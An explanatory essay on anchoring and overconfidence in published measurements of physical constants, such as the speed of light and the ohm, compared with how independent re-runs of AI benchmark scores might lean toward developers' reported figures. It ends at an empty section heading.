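# Anchoring on earlier published values: physical constants and AI benchmark scores

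## Measurement error, anchoring and benchmark scores

A physical constant, such as the speed of light or the charge of the electron, has a single value, and physicists have measured the best-known constants many times. For some of them, new results stayed close to the earlier published value for years, until better experiments showed that value was wrong. The usual citation for this pattern is Henrion and Fischhoff's 1986 study of reported uncertainties. A common explanation is anchoring, the influence of a previously known number on a judgment or a reported result.

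AI researchers test a model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, and publish the percentage it gets right. Other teams then test the same model on the same tasks, often knowing the published score. If later measurements of a physical constant lean toward earlier ones, later reports of a model's score might too.

The analogy holds only if the measurement leaves room for judgment and the new result agrees with the old one because of the old one's influence, rather than because of something else the two have in common.

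### Random and systematic error

Every measurement has some error. Part of it is random, which *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) traces to unpredictable fluctuations in the measuring process. Random errors scatter repeated readings around the true value, and averaging many readings reduces their effect. Systematic error shifts all the readings in the same direction. In *Systematic Errors*, Barlow gives the example of an experimenter who uses a steel rule marked correctly for 15 °C in a warmer laboratory, without allowing for the metal's expansion. The warm rule is slightly too long, so every reading is slightly too short, and the average of a thousand readings would be very precise but still too low. *How to Incorporate Systematic Effects into Parameter Determination* (2023) explains that such effects may not show up in the spread of the results and do not necessarily shrink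 as more data are collected.

Physicists publish a value with a reported uncertainty, the plus-or-minus range around it. The random part of that range comes from the scatter in the readings, and the systematic part comes from what the researchers know about their apparatus. In the steel rule example, an experimenter who knows both temperatures and the expansion coefficient can correct the reading and remove the error. One who knows that the rule expanded but forgot to record the temperature can estimate the possible effect and widen the range. One who never thought of expansion has made a mistake that the published range does not cover.

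Statistics is of limited help with mistakes. Barlow lists eight readings of the same quantity: 1.23, 1.25, 1.24, 1.25, 1.21, 1.52, 1.22 and 1.27. The 1.52 is clearly out of line with the others. It could be 1.25 copied down wrongly, a reading from apparatus that had not warmed up, a discovery, or the only correct value of the eight. No formula can determine which, so someone has to use their judgment.

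A systematic mistake is worse because it makes all eight readings wrong together, so none stands out. To notice it, the experimenter has to think critically about the analysis, ask colleagues, vary the method, or compare the result with something from outside the experiment. The published value is the most convenient outside comparison. Barlow writes that "you can never prove that an analysis is perfect", so the experimenter also has to decide when to stop looking for mistakes.

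### Why successive results agree

Suppose a new result lands closer to an old one than the errors should allow. At least four things could be behind it.

The old number may have anchored the researcher's judgment. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes early measurements of the electron's g-factor, which relates its magnetism to its rotation and which physicists now put at roughly 2. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas expected 1 and measured 1.02 ± 0.10. Around the same time, the American physicist Barnett got 2.0 and 2.3 in two separate sets of experiments, both close to the modern value. After hearing about the Einstein and de Haas result, he repeated his work and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4, adding that 1.0 lay within his error bars.

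Selective error-checking works differently because it can bias a result even when researchers judge each reading well. They look for faults when a result looks wrong and publish when it looks right. Every correction can be valid, but the choice of when to check affects which errors remain. The stopping rule, physicist Raymond Birge's account of anchoring, is of this type. Jeng's example is the first quantitative measurement of the pressure of light, in which Nichols and Hull agreed with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Two later physicists, Bell and Green, rechecked the data and found a wrong value for a physical constant, logarithms to the wrong base and several mistakes with units. Correcting these increased the disagreement to 10%. Jeng can only guess that Nichols and Hull would have rechecked their calculations if the same mistakes had pushed the result away from the theory, but the guess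 is plausible. The mechanism is the same as in anchoring on an earlier measurement, although the expected value here came from a theory. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) describes the same habit in computer science, where researchers readily accept an experiment if their change speeds up a system but inspect every step if it slows the system down.

Selective checking and biased reading are often hard to tell apart from the outside. The historian Peter Galison, whom Jeng cites, suspects that Einstein and de Haas fixed the errors that raised their g-factor and left alone the ones that lowered it. If so, their result came from selective checking, although the published value looks just like the product of a biased reading.

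Publication selection is another effect. *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference* defines it as occurring when a study's chance of being published depends on what it found. If results far from the accepted value go unpublished, the published ones will cluster around that value even when every experimenter worked impeccably. Referees can produce either effect. *Not Normal* (2016), a comparison of repeated measurements across several sciences, notes that tough questions from editors and referees can block a paper or lead its authors to investigate further.

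The remaining cause is shared methods or inputs. Two laboratories that use the same type of instrument, or take a calibration figure from the same table, share the same systematic error, so their results would agree even if neither had seen the other's. Anchored judgment, selective checking and publication selection, by contrast, are responses to the earlier value and would disappear if nobody involved knew it.

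Published data rarely show which cause was at work. *Not Normal* reports that physics measurements agree more closely when they are published close together in time, which physicists call the bandwagon effect. It infers that the measurements were biased "either by expectations or common methodologies", but does not establish which.

Astronomers have argued over whether published distances to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, were anchored on an earlier value. Before 2001, these distances ranged from about 18.1 to 18.8 on the logarithmic scale that astronomers use. In 2001 a Hubble Space Telescope team adopted 18.50 ± 0.10. In *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance*, Schaefer (2007) collected 31 papers from after 2002 and found that 68% of their values differed from 18.50 by no more than half their stated uncertainty, when only about 38% should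 have. He argued that either researchers had selected or adjusted their values toward 18.50, or their stated uncertainties were about twice as large as they should have been. He also looked for shared inputs among the 13 papers that relied on Cepheids, a kind of pulsating star, and found little overlap, though one paper only added a correction to an earlier paper's result.

Overlarge error bars cannot fully explain the clustering, because the scatter of the values also fell, from 0.13 or more in the late 1990s to 0.06 or less from 2003. Better methods could have reduced the scatter, but Schaefer replies that methods improve gradually and this change took two years at most. Other astronomers were not convinced. *Clustering of Local Group distances* (2014) concludes that strong publication bias is unlikely to be the main driver of the clustering, and a 2016 sequel on the Galactic Center adds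 that a narrowing range of published values does not by itself imply a bandwagon effect. The sequel also uses "bandwagon effect" and "publication bias" interchangeably, which makes the dispute harder to follow, because the bandwagon effect is a pattern in the results and publication selection is only one of its possible causes. Schaefer's timing argument is decent evidence that the 2001 value affected later ones, but it does not show how.

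### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark score is also a measurement. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) compare benchmarks to psychological tests, with the model as the test taker, the tasks as the test items, and the score as an average over the items.

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, is a simple example of how a benchmark score is produced. Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks, describes the steps in *Why benchmarking is hard*. The evaluator puts each question and its four possible answers into a prompt, which might tell the model to think step by step and finish with a letter. A harness sends the prompt to the model and reads the reply. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) defines a harness as the code that runs tasks, calls models and scores outputs. A grader then marks the reply right or wrong. For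 GPQA-Diamond, the grader is usually a script that searches for the letter. Coding benchmarks run the model's program against tests, and some benchmarks with free-form answers use another language model as the judge. Finally, the harness averages the marks. The "reporting rule" is Masters and colleagues' term for the procedure that turns the recorded outputs into a published score. It includes decisions such as what to do with a run that crashed.

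When the marks are all right or wrong, the random error of the average has a simple formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out. For a model that gets a share p of n tasks right, the standard error is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the same score would have a standard error of 2.8 points.

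The formula treats the tasks as independent random draws from a much larger pool of similar ones. It therefore combines random variation in which tasks ended up in the benchmark with random variation in how the model answered them in a particular run. Miller separates the two by writing the variance of the score as (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n, where x is the model's long-run success rate on a task and σ² is the run-to-run variance on a task. In his worked example, where x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, run-to-run variation accounts for two-thirds of the total variance.

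Rerunning a model on the same benchmark reuses the same questions, so the choice of questions adds no variation between runs. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and shows that the simple standard error is too wide for the fixed questions. Close agreement between runs can therefore be mistaken for anchoring. Even without anchoring, two runs should agree more closely than the simple standard error suggests, and a model that gave identical answers every time would get identical scores.

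### What the evaluator can choose

The standard error also leaves out the effects of the evaluator's decisions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), lists many of them: the wording of the prompt, the sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's replies are), how much reasoning the model may do, how many attempts it gets and how to combine them, which company serves the model, whether its safeguards are on, and who or what does the grading.

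How much the test setup affects scores varies a lot between benchmarks. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond and found different prompts in each and default temperatures from 0 to 1. Varying the prompt and temperature on one model gave average scores from 74% to 80%, a range within the noise for so few questions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems, changing the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) moved the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The set of problems can also differ. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems.

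Some of these choices act like the warm steel rule. Epoch AI found providers that cut off a model's answers below the length limit they advertised. This can lower the score on every run, so rerunning the benchmark through the same provider will not reveal the error. Other choices have no correct setting. Temperatures of 0 and 0.5 are both legitimate, but the resulting scores measure slightly different things, whereas all measurements of the speed of light are of the same quantity.

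An evaluator may well discover that a provider is cutting answers short by noticing that the score is lower than the developer's. The International Network recommends that evaluators check that results on a small exploratory set are broadly consistent with published scores, and that they "investigate substantial discrepancies". Epoch AI likewise describes evaluators of open models who experiment at length with outside providers, trying to replicate known scores.

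This is very close to selective error-checking, since evaluators search for faults only when their score disagrees with the developer's. The advice is still sensible, because providers do serve models badly and the developer's number may be the best available clue. The small size of the exploratory set also limits the harm. The International Network suggests about two to five items, and with five items and 80% accuracy the standard error is 18 points, so only a gross failure would stand out. It also tells evaluators to keep the items for the final score separate and to document every change they make. An evaluator who ignores this guidance and adjusts the full benchmark run until it produces the known score could much more easily reproduce somebody else's mistake.

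### Reports, re-measurements and copies

Testing whether a second score is anchored on the first requires a second measurement. The score that later readers know is usually the one the developer reported. An outside re-measurement is a new run of the same model on the same benchmark, like a new experiment in physics. A copied score always matches the original, so it adds no evidence, and counting copies as measurements exaggerates how well scores agree. In its own collection, Epoch AI separates the benchmarks it runs itself from results it takes from leaderboards and primary sources.

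In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 public results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. For 180 pairs with both a developer's report and an outside one, the developers' entries gave none of the basic settings needed for a rerun, and the outside entries gave an average of 16.6% of them. When several organizations reported the same metric, their scores often disagreed. Of 181 such groups, 94 exceeded the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues had set for divergence.

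Published scores and independent runs agree much more closely on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI compared its own runs with published scores for eight models, one per developer. Seven of the scores came from the developers and one from an outside evaluator whose figure the company had endorsed. GPT-5 had 85.7% by OpenAI's account and 84.5% by Epoch AI's; the widest gap, for Llama 4 Maverick, was 2.8 points. All eight gaps were within one of Epoch AI's standard errors. Honest runs could easily have agreed this closely, because those standard errors are probably too large for this comparison. For Opus 4.1, at 73.2%, Epoch AI gives a standard error of 3.2 points, almost exactly what the simple formula yields for 198 questions, so it includes the luck of which questions the benchmark contains. Both sides used the same questions. If the standard errors were appropriate and the published scores were exact,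 agreement this close would happen only about one time in twenty, which might suggest the same problem as in the Magellanic Cloud measurements.

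## Henrion and Fischhoff's 1986 study of reported uncertainties

Whether two results agree too closely depends on how far apart their stated uncertainties suggest they should be, so the comparison is misleading if researchers routinely state ranges that are too narrow or too wide. In a 1986 article in the *American Journal of Physics*, Max Henrion, a decision analyst, and Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist known for work on overconfidence, examined how well the published ranges for physical constants had held up. They found that physicists had underestimated their errors. Writers often cite the article for anchoring, but it has much less evidence on that.

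*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 1986, reprinted in a psychology collection in 2002) opens with two results that went wrong. One was Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which he made by watching charged drops of oil in air. Fifteen years later, his result turned out to be off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. If errors followed the normal distribution (the bell curve), one that large would occur about once in 370 measurements.

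The other result concerns a measure of how strongly nature violates CP invariance, a symmetry between matter and antimatter. Six measurements from before 1973 agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements consistently differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nobody had found an explanation in the experimental procedures.

Striking cases like these are easy to find in a long history, so they don't show that physicists' error estimates are generally bad. Finding out whether they are requires counting the misses across whole series of measurements.

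### Youden's complaint

Youden, a statistician at the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), had already raised this suspicion in *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961). He observed that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the error either had estimated. He thought the calculated errors had as little to do with the real ones as "the promptness with which the investigator answered his mail".

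His explanation was that experimenters often based the estimate on a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. Careful control makes the readings agree closely, so the estimated error is small, but it does not reduce a systematic error like that of the warm steel rule.

Youden's complaint is that laboratories disagree too much, which is close to the opposite of anchoring. If the second laboratory had adjusted its work until it matched the first, there would have been no large gap. Weaker anchoring is still possible, and error bars that are much too small can hide a good deal of it. Suppose two laboratories would have differed by ten times their stated error, and knowing the first result halves the gap. They still differ by five times the stated error, and a reader would see only a disagreement.

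Youden's remark was general and included no count. According to Shlyakhter's *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (1994), Bukhvostov in 1973 and Henrion and Fischhoff in 1986 made the first attempts to quantify overconfidence in physical measurements.

### The data and the "true" values

Henrion and Fischhoff collected published measurements of the speed of light and other constants, estimates of the properties of elementary particles, and successive recommended values. To produce recommended values, specialists compute the set of values that best fits the available measurements of many constants, which physical laws connect to one another. Metrologists call this an adjustment of the constants.

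Recommended values are a harder test of physicists' judgment than single measurements. An experimenter can say that the error bar covers only the known faults of one apparatus, but the specialists who compile recommended values have seen the disagreements between experiments and are supposed to allow for them. CCSP (2008), a draft report from the US Climate Change Science Program, makes the same distinction in discussing the study.

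Henrion and Fischhoff judged whether an old range contained the true value by checking it against the best modern value. This is safest for the speed of light, because an international agreement in 1983 fixed the speed at exactly 299,792.458 kilometres per second and defined the metre from it. The modern values of the other quantities still have some uncertainty.

The newer value's own uncertainty has little effect on the comparison. Shlyakhter, who later ran similar comparisons, kept only cases in which the new stated uncertainty was at least four times smaller than the old one. When it is exactly four times smaller, it widens the expected difference between old and new values by a factor of √(1 + 1/16), or about 3%. A perfectly calibrated physicist would then appear to miss a 98% interval 2.4% of the time instead of 2%, far too small an increase to account for what Henrion and Fischhoff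 found.

A modern value could also have an error that its error bar doesn't cover. If it is wrong because the researchers leaned toward older results, the old ranges will look better than they were. Anchoring therefore lowers the measured rate of misses until someone reports a value that isn't pulled toward the old one.

### The surprise index

Henrion and Fischhoff borrowed their measures from psychology. In a typical calibration experiment, a psychologist asks people for a range that they are 98% sure contains a quantity they don't know exactly, such as the length of a river. The surprise index is the percentage of those ranges that do not contain the true value. Someone whose confidence is justified scores 2%.

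Physicists rarely publish 98% ranges, but one can convert what they do publish. Let A be the published value, Δ its standard deviation and a the true value. The size of the miss, in units of the stated error, is

x = (a − A) / Δ

If the errors are normally distributed and Δ is right, x lies between −2.33 and 2.33 in 98% of cases. A value of x outside that range counts as a surprise.

Two successive recommended values of the proton's magnetic moment, measured in nuclear magnetons for protons in water, are an example. The 1969 value was 2.792709, with a standard deviation of 0.000017. Its 98% interval extended 2.33 standard deviations in each direction, from about 2.792669 to 2.792749. The 1973 value was 2.7927740, with an uncertainty about fifteen times smaller. It is nearly four of the 1969 standard deviations from the earlier value and outside the 98% interval, so the 1969 estimate counts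 as one surprise.

The interquartile index also measures calibration, but in the middle of the distribution. It is the percentage of true values that fall within roughly 0.67 standard deviations of the reported value, a range that should contain half of them. Good calibration gives 50%, and a lower figure means the ranges are too narrow.

The two measures are more useful together. If physicists estimate their errors well but one in ten makes a blunder, the surprise index will be high, while the interquartile index will stay fairly close to 50%. If everybody's ranges are too narrow, the surprise index will also be high, but the interquartile index will fall below 50%.

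### How often the ranges failed

For 306 estimates of particle properties, the surprise index was 7%, or about 21 surprises where good calibration would give about six. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the index ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. The interquartile indices were also well below 50%, so a few large errors among otherwise well-calibrated estimates cannot explain the result.

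The indices for small sets need careful interpretation because one surprise changes them a lot. In a set of 14, one surprise gives an index of 7%, and a perfectly calibrated group would have at least one about a quarter of the time. Two surprises give the median figure of 14%, and chance would produce two or more only about 3% of the time. An index of 57% would mean eight surprises in a set of 14, when the expected number is less than one. The lowest figure could therefore be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain why all seven sets are above 2%, with half of them at 14% or more.

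An easier way to read these percentages is to ask how much larger the real errors were than the stated ones. If real errors have the normal shape and exceed the stated errors by a constant factor, then:

| Surprise index | Real error relative to stated error |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 |
| 7% | 1.3 |
| 14% | 1.6 |
| 57% | 4.1 |

So the typical set is consistent with physicists who should have made their error bars about 60% wider, which is a real but moderate fault. In the worst set, the error bars were four times too small, which made them nearly useless.

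The constant factor is a simplification. Shlyakhter found that very large misses are far more common than any normal distribution predicts, and *Not Normal*, which covers 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, also found that outliers are common.

One mistake can also cause several surprises. Because an adjustment ties many constants together, one bad measurement can shift several recommended values. In 1981, for example, metrologists expected a problem with the Faraday constant to cause significant changes in several of the 1973 recommended values. Measurements made with the same instrument can also share an error. A surprise index of 57% may therefore come from a few mistakes that affected many estimates. The error bars were still inadequate, because they were supposed to allow for shared mistakes too, but estimates that share a mistake provide less evidence than the same number of independent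 estimates.

Publication selection is a less serious worry here than in fields where many small studies go unpublished, because physicists publish nearly all measurements of this kind. Selection could produce the pattern if journals preferred results that stood out, since the published ranges would then miss the true value too often even if every physicist had calculated them correctly. The worry hardly applies to recommended values, because their compilers publish the whole set whatever the results.

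Henrion and Fischhoff concluded that the physicists' record resembled the one psychologists had found in the laboratory. According to CCSP's summary, surprise indices in psychology experiments ranged from 5% to 50%, and interquartile indices were typically between 20% and 40%. The physicists' surprise indices cover almost the same range. The similarity is understandable because physicists can calculate random error but, like the psychologists' subjects, have no formula for unknown systematic error and must use judgment to allow for it.

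The blog post *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) offers a later check on physicists' calibration, using the history graphs of the Particle Data Group, the collaboration that compiles particle measurements. Six of the quantities, about half of those shown, had moved outside their original error bars. The post calls this entirely reasonable because the bars are 68% intervals. Only about a third should have moved outside, but with a dozen graphs, six or more would do so by chance about one time in seven. The graphs are therefore compatible with both good calibration and mild overconfidence. The Particle Data Group describes most of the histories as "a dull progression toward greater precision", with values quite consistent with the first ones plotted.

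### The speed-of-light graph

The best-known part of the article is a graph of speed-of-light measurements from 1875 to 1958, each with its standard error. If the error bars were right and the experiments independent, the points would scatter on both sides of the modern value, and about two-thirds of the bars would include it. The scatter would also narrow as the instruments improved.

Measurements of the speed of light form clusters. New results agree with the preceding ones for years, then shift by several error bars and settle at another level. The most famous cluster dates from the 1930s and early 1940s, when measurements converged on a value about 17 kilometres per second too low. The shifts looked real enough that some physicists suggested the speed of light was changing. De Bray proposed a steady decrease and Edmondson a regular oscillation.

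Overconfidence can explain why the modern value lies outside so many of the error bars, but not why the results cluster. If each physicist had only understated an independent error, successive results would miss the true value in different directions and disagree with one another as badly as Youden complained they did. Several results in a row that miss on the same side, by similar amounts, must have something in common.

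That common element could be the earlier published value, and Birge's stopping rule would produce such a pattern. But it could equally be a type of instrument or a correction that several teams used. The graph doesn't show which instruments or corrections each team used, or what the team knew before it finished its analysis. It is therefore at most suggestive evidence of anchoring, and learning more would require going through the experiments one by one.

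### The ohm that was too close to one

One series in the study, on the ohm (the unit of electrical resistance), showed the opposite pattern. The absolute ohm is the resistance that satisfies the unit's definition, which is based on units such as the metre and the second. Comparing every resistor with the definition would be very laborious, so the National Bureau of Standards used a group of carefully made resistors as the US standard ohm. Physicists then measured the ratio of the absolute ohm to this standard.

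The Bureau meant its resistors to be one ohm, so everyone who measured the ratio expected a result very close to one. The results were closer to one than was likely given the stated uncertainties.

A stated uncertainty implies how much results should scatter, so results can agree too closely. If the standard deviations are correct, roughly three results in ten should lie more than one standard deviation from the true value. A series of ten with none that far away would occur only about 2% of the time. When such a series does occur, either the stated uncertainties are too large or something is making the results agree more closely than they should.

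The unusually close agreement of the ohm results is the article's most direct sign of expectation bias. Everywhere else, the results missed by more than their reported uncertainties would predict, which underestimated errors are enough to explain. But underestimated errors would have made the ohm results look too scattered, not too close together. The experimenters also expected a value of one before they began, and the results clustered around that value. Henrion and Fischhoff suggested that this expectation had influenced the results.

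The other explanation is that the ohm experimenters overestimated their errors, which was also a possible explanation for the Magellanic Cloud distances. Given the rest of the study, this would make them unusual among physicists. But people who maintain a national standard have good reasons to be cautious. Industry depends on their numbers, and a standards laboratory is harmed more by reporting a range that misses the true value than by reporting one that is slightly too wide.

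Unusually close agreement in one set could also be luck, which is harder to rule out if that set is the most extreme of several. Suppose a single set had a 1-in-100 chance of agreeing so closely. With eight independent sets, the chance that at least one would do so is about 8%.

The ohm ratio also differs from the speed of light in where the expected value came from. The expected ratio of 1 was the value the Bureau had aimed for when it set up its standard, not just the result of an earlier experiment. The series is therefore evidence that an expected value can pull measurements towards it, but less direct evidence that a previously published measurement can do so. Selective error-checking would work the same way in both cases, though.

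### What later writers added

Henrion and Fischhoff showed numerically, for several kinds of data, that the stated ranges were too narrow. They suggested that expectations had affected the ohm results, but they did not measure how much any published value had influenced the next one. Their main statistics could not have measured this, because the surprise index compares each estimate with the modern value and ignores the order in which the estimates appeared. Shuffling the dates of all the speed-of-light measurements could remove the clusters without changing the index.

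The article's reputation for anchoring probably comes largely from people reproducing its graph with their own explanations. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag*, for example, calls the article the "locus classicus" for constants that do not move steadily toward the truth, and correctly reports its main finding as overconfidence. The post then argues that people anchor on early data because nothing else is available at first, and that researchers look for bugs mainly when a result differs from what they expected. Both ideas are sensible, but the post offers them as general explanations and doesn't credit them to Henrion and Fischhoff. A hurried reader who sees them a few paragraphs below the graph could easily assume that the 1986 article established them.

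In the post's small simulation of the first idea, an observer estimates the average of a stream of random numbers but gives double weight to the first nine. If those nine are high, the estimate starts high and comes down slowly. After 100 numbers, the first nine carry 18/109 of the total weight, or about 17%, when they should carry 9%. After 1,000, they carry about 2%, so the error is almost gone.

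The simulation is a reasonable picture of how a reader might cling to early reports, but it doesn't closely match the speed-of-light graph. Its estimate drifts smoothly toward the right answer and never stays at a wrong level for years before jumping. The new data in the simulation are also sound, and only the observer's summary of them is biased. In the physics cases, the new data themselves may have been biased, and if so, a later reader couldn't correct the error by weighting them properly.

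### Remedies

Given their main finding, Henrion and Fischhoff wanted physicists to know about the bias. Readers who know the record can treat a stated precision with some caution, and experimenters can use psychologists' findings on overconfidence to make better estimates.

People may be able to learn to judge their own uncertainty. Research on calibration found overconfidence in most tasks, but weather forecasters, who usually had several years' experience of stating probabilities, were quite well calibrated. A forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and does so hundreds of times a year. Physicists get feedback much more slowly (Millikan's error took fifteen years to come to light), so simply knowing about overconfidence may not help them much. Discouragingly, Shlyakhter found that although successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime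 got closer to the modern value, their errors did not shrink relative to the stated uncertainties.

Shlyakhter therefore preferred a mechanical correction, which multiplies the reported uncertainty by a safety factor taken from the past record of similar measurements. This does not require anyone to become better at judging uncertainty. For a field with a surprise index of 14%, the factor would be about 1.6, based on the calculation above.

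Widening the ranges also makes a real conflict between theory and measurement easier to miss. Henrion and Fischhoff point out that physicists need reliable uncertainties above all to test whether the two are consistent. Laboratories also differ in how good their estimates are, so a common factor widens the careful ones' ranges more than it should. Hardly anyone notices when a range is too wide, though one that is too narrow eventually embarrasses somebody. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, says that compilers of the constants face a dilemma of "safety versus precision".

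Another approach is to look for systematic errors directly. Youden's article cites the statistical literature on factorial experiments, in which the experimenter changes several conditions in a planned pattern and works out the effect of each. For a length measurement, this might mean using two rules, two room temperatures and two observers in different combinations. If the result depends on the temperature, the experimenter learns of a fault that repeating the measurement at a single temperature, however carefully, would not have revealed. The method only works for conditions that somebody thinks to vary.

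Under the planned pattern, experimenters commit to a list of checks in advance, so they have less freedom to stop as soon as the answer looks familiar. This matters more for anchoring than for overconfidence. A safety factor does not protect against anchoring. If a series of results has clustered around an old value because of what the experimenters expected, multiplying the error bars by 1.6 may widen the ranges enough to include the true value, but the results will still be clustered around the old one.

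## How the accepted values of single constants changed

A graph of results cannot show why they cluster, but for a few constants, physicists and historians have recorded much of what happened between one accepted value and the next. The shape of the record is one clue. If every new result landed halfway between the previous one and the true value, the published values would approach it steadily, with the error halving each time. If they instead stay near a wrong value for a long time and then jump, either the pull toward earlier results was stronger or all the experiments shared an error.

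### The speed of light, 1935 to 1950

Raymond Birge, the Berkeley physicist behind the stopping rule, published his first list of recommended constants in 1929. For the speed of light he chose 299,796 ± 4 km/s, which Albert Michelson had measured with a rotating mirror. In this method, light travels from a spinning mirror to a fixed one and back. The spinning mirror turns slightly before the light returns, and the resulting displacement of the image gives the travel time. According to Grégis, Birge also considered two other results. An electrical measurement by Rosa and Dorsey, 299,790 ± 10 km/s, agreed with Michelson's but was too imprecise to change the answer. Birge excluded Jean Mercier's 299,700 ± 30 km/s because he doubted the theory behind it. The value he chose was less than 4 km/s from the modern value of 299,792.458 km/s.

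The next big experiment was further off. Michelson began it in 1929 near Laguna Beach, California, and died before it was finished. His collaborators Pease and Pearson took almost 3,000 readings over two years and published 299,774 km/s in 1935. The philosopher Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, sets out this result and those that followed:

| Year | Experimenters | Method | Speed (km/s) | Difference from modern value |
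|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | Rotating mirror | 299,774 ± 6 | −18.5 |
| 1937 | Anderson | Kerr cell | 299,771 ± 15 | −21.5 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | Kerr cell | 299,771 ± 10 | −21.5 |
| 1941 | Anderson | Kerr cell | 299,776 ± 14 | −16.5 |
| 1947 | Essen | Cavity resonator | 299,793 ± 9 | +0.5 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | Kerr cell | 299,796 ± 2 | +3.5 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | Radar | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | −0.1 |
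| 1950 | Bergstrand | Kerr cell | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | +0.2 |

A Kerr cell is a very fast electrical shutter for light. Anderson and Hüttel used one to make a beam flicker, sent the light along two paths of different lengths, and compared the flickers electrically when they arrived. Essen used microwaves in a metal cylinder, whose resonant frequency depends on its dimensions and the speed of the waves.

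Birge had recommended 299,776 ± 4 in 1934, based partly on preliminary data from Pease and Pearson, and he recommended it again in his 1941 survey. Anderson and Hüttel therefore both had a precise published number to compare their results with.

The four results for the speed of light from 1935 to 1941 are all between 16 and 22 km/s too low, with no upward trend. From 1947, every result in the table is within 4 km/s of the modern value. The change was so abrupt that in 1955 Scientific American's *The Speed of Light* raised the possibility that the speed itself had changed in the previous 20 years.

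The 1935 result is hard to explain by anchoring on an earlier measurement. The accepted value at the time was Michelson's own, 299,796 km/s. If his collaborators had looked for errors until they reproduced it, they would have published a value close to it, but theirs was 22 km/s lower. Anchoring might explain why Anderson and Hüttel agreed with Pease and Pearson, but the original error must have had another cause.

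### How radar exposed the error

During the Second World War, British bombers used a system called Oboe to find targets in poor visibility. It calculated distance by multiplying the speed of light by the time a radar signal took to travel between the aircraft and ground stations. Its engineers found systematic discrepancies, which largely disappeared when they replaced Birge's value for the speed of light with 299,787.6 km/s.

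Birge's value for the speed of light was too low by about one part in 18,000, so it made every radar distance about 5.5 metres too short per 100 kilometres. Because this error grows in proportion to the distance, it can be distinguished from the effect of a delay in the electronics, which would add the same error to every distance.

Carl Aslakson found such a pattern while adapting Shoran, an American blind-bombing system, for surveying. He compared radar distances with ground surveys and, when they disagreed, rechecked the devices and the calculations. As a last resort, he calculated the speed of light that would make each radar distance match the survey. The average was 299,792.4 km/s. He then learned that Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had analysed the same kind of discrepancy and found a correction that implied 299,792.3. The two analyses were separate, but both relied on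 Shoran, so their agreement doesn't rule out a fault in the system. Essen's and Bergstrand's results are better support because they came from different equipment.

The discrepancy was hard to attribute to an error in the accepted speed of light. Aslakson, in *The Velocity of Light*, a later review of the measurements, recalls that the radar researchers had to develop their own corrections for the atmosphere, which made any claim about the constant look doubtful. Surveyors were also cautious, and ground surveys were commonly taken to be accurate to one part in 25,000, an error only slightly smaller than the discrepancy. By one formula that Aslakson quotes, the error over 100 miles was nearer one part in 200,000. The overstated uncertainty helped keep a wrong value in use, since anyone who wanted to keep 299,776 could blame the survey.

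Much as the stopping rule predicts, Aslakson looked for faults when his result disagreed with the accepted value. But he did not end up agreeing with that value, because he also had to match distances on the ground. He could not have done that by adjusting his calculations while keeping the old speed. The laboratory experimenters of the 1930s had no such independent check.

### Birge's explanation

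In 1957 Birge looked back at the eight results behind his 1941 recommendation. Six investigators had obtained them by four completely different methods, and the results agreed with one another about twice as closely as their probable errors implied. (The true error is as likely as not to exceed the probable error.) All the methods could have systematic errors, but Birge found it very surprising that the errors were all in the same direction and about the same size.

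Birge's explanation was how investigators decide when to stop looking for errors. A new precision experiment has many faults at first, and its early results are far from the accepted value. The investigator finds and removes the faults one at a time until the result is close to the accepted value. "Then he stops!" Any remaining errors go into the published figure. Bokulich and Bocchi note in *Kuhn’s ‘5th Law of Thermodynamics’* that Birge got this idea from a conversation with Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel Prize-winning experimental physicist at Berkeley. In 1965 Cohen and DuMond, who had taken over Birge's work on the constants, called the effect "intellectual phase locking", by analogy with oscillators that synchronize.

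The stopping rule can explain both of Birge's observations. Experimenters who stop near the same number will agree too well, and if that number is wrong, they will all be wrong in the same direction, whatever their methods. Experimenters can follow the rule without being dishonest. But Lawrence was speaking from general experience, not from the notebooks of Anderson or Hüttel, so the plateau could have arisen this way, but his account doesn't establish that it did.

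### What the experiments had in common

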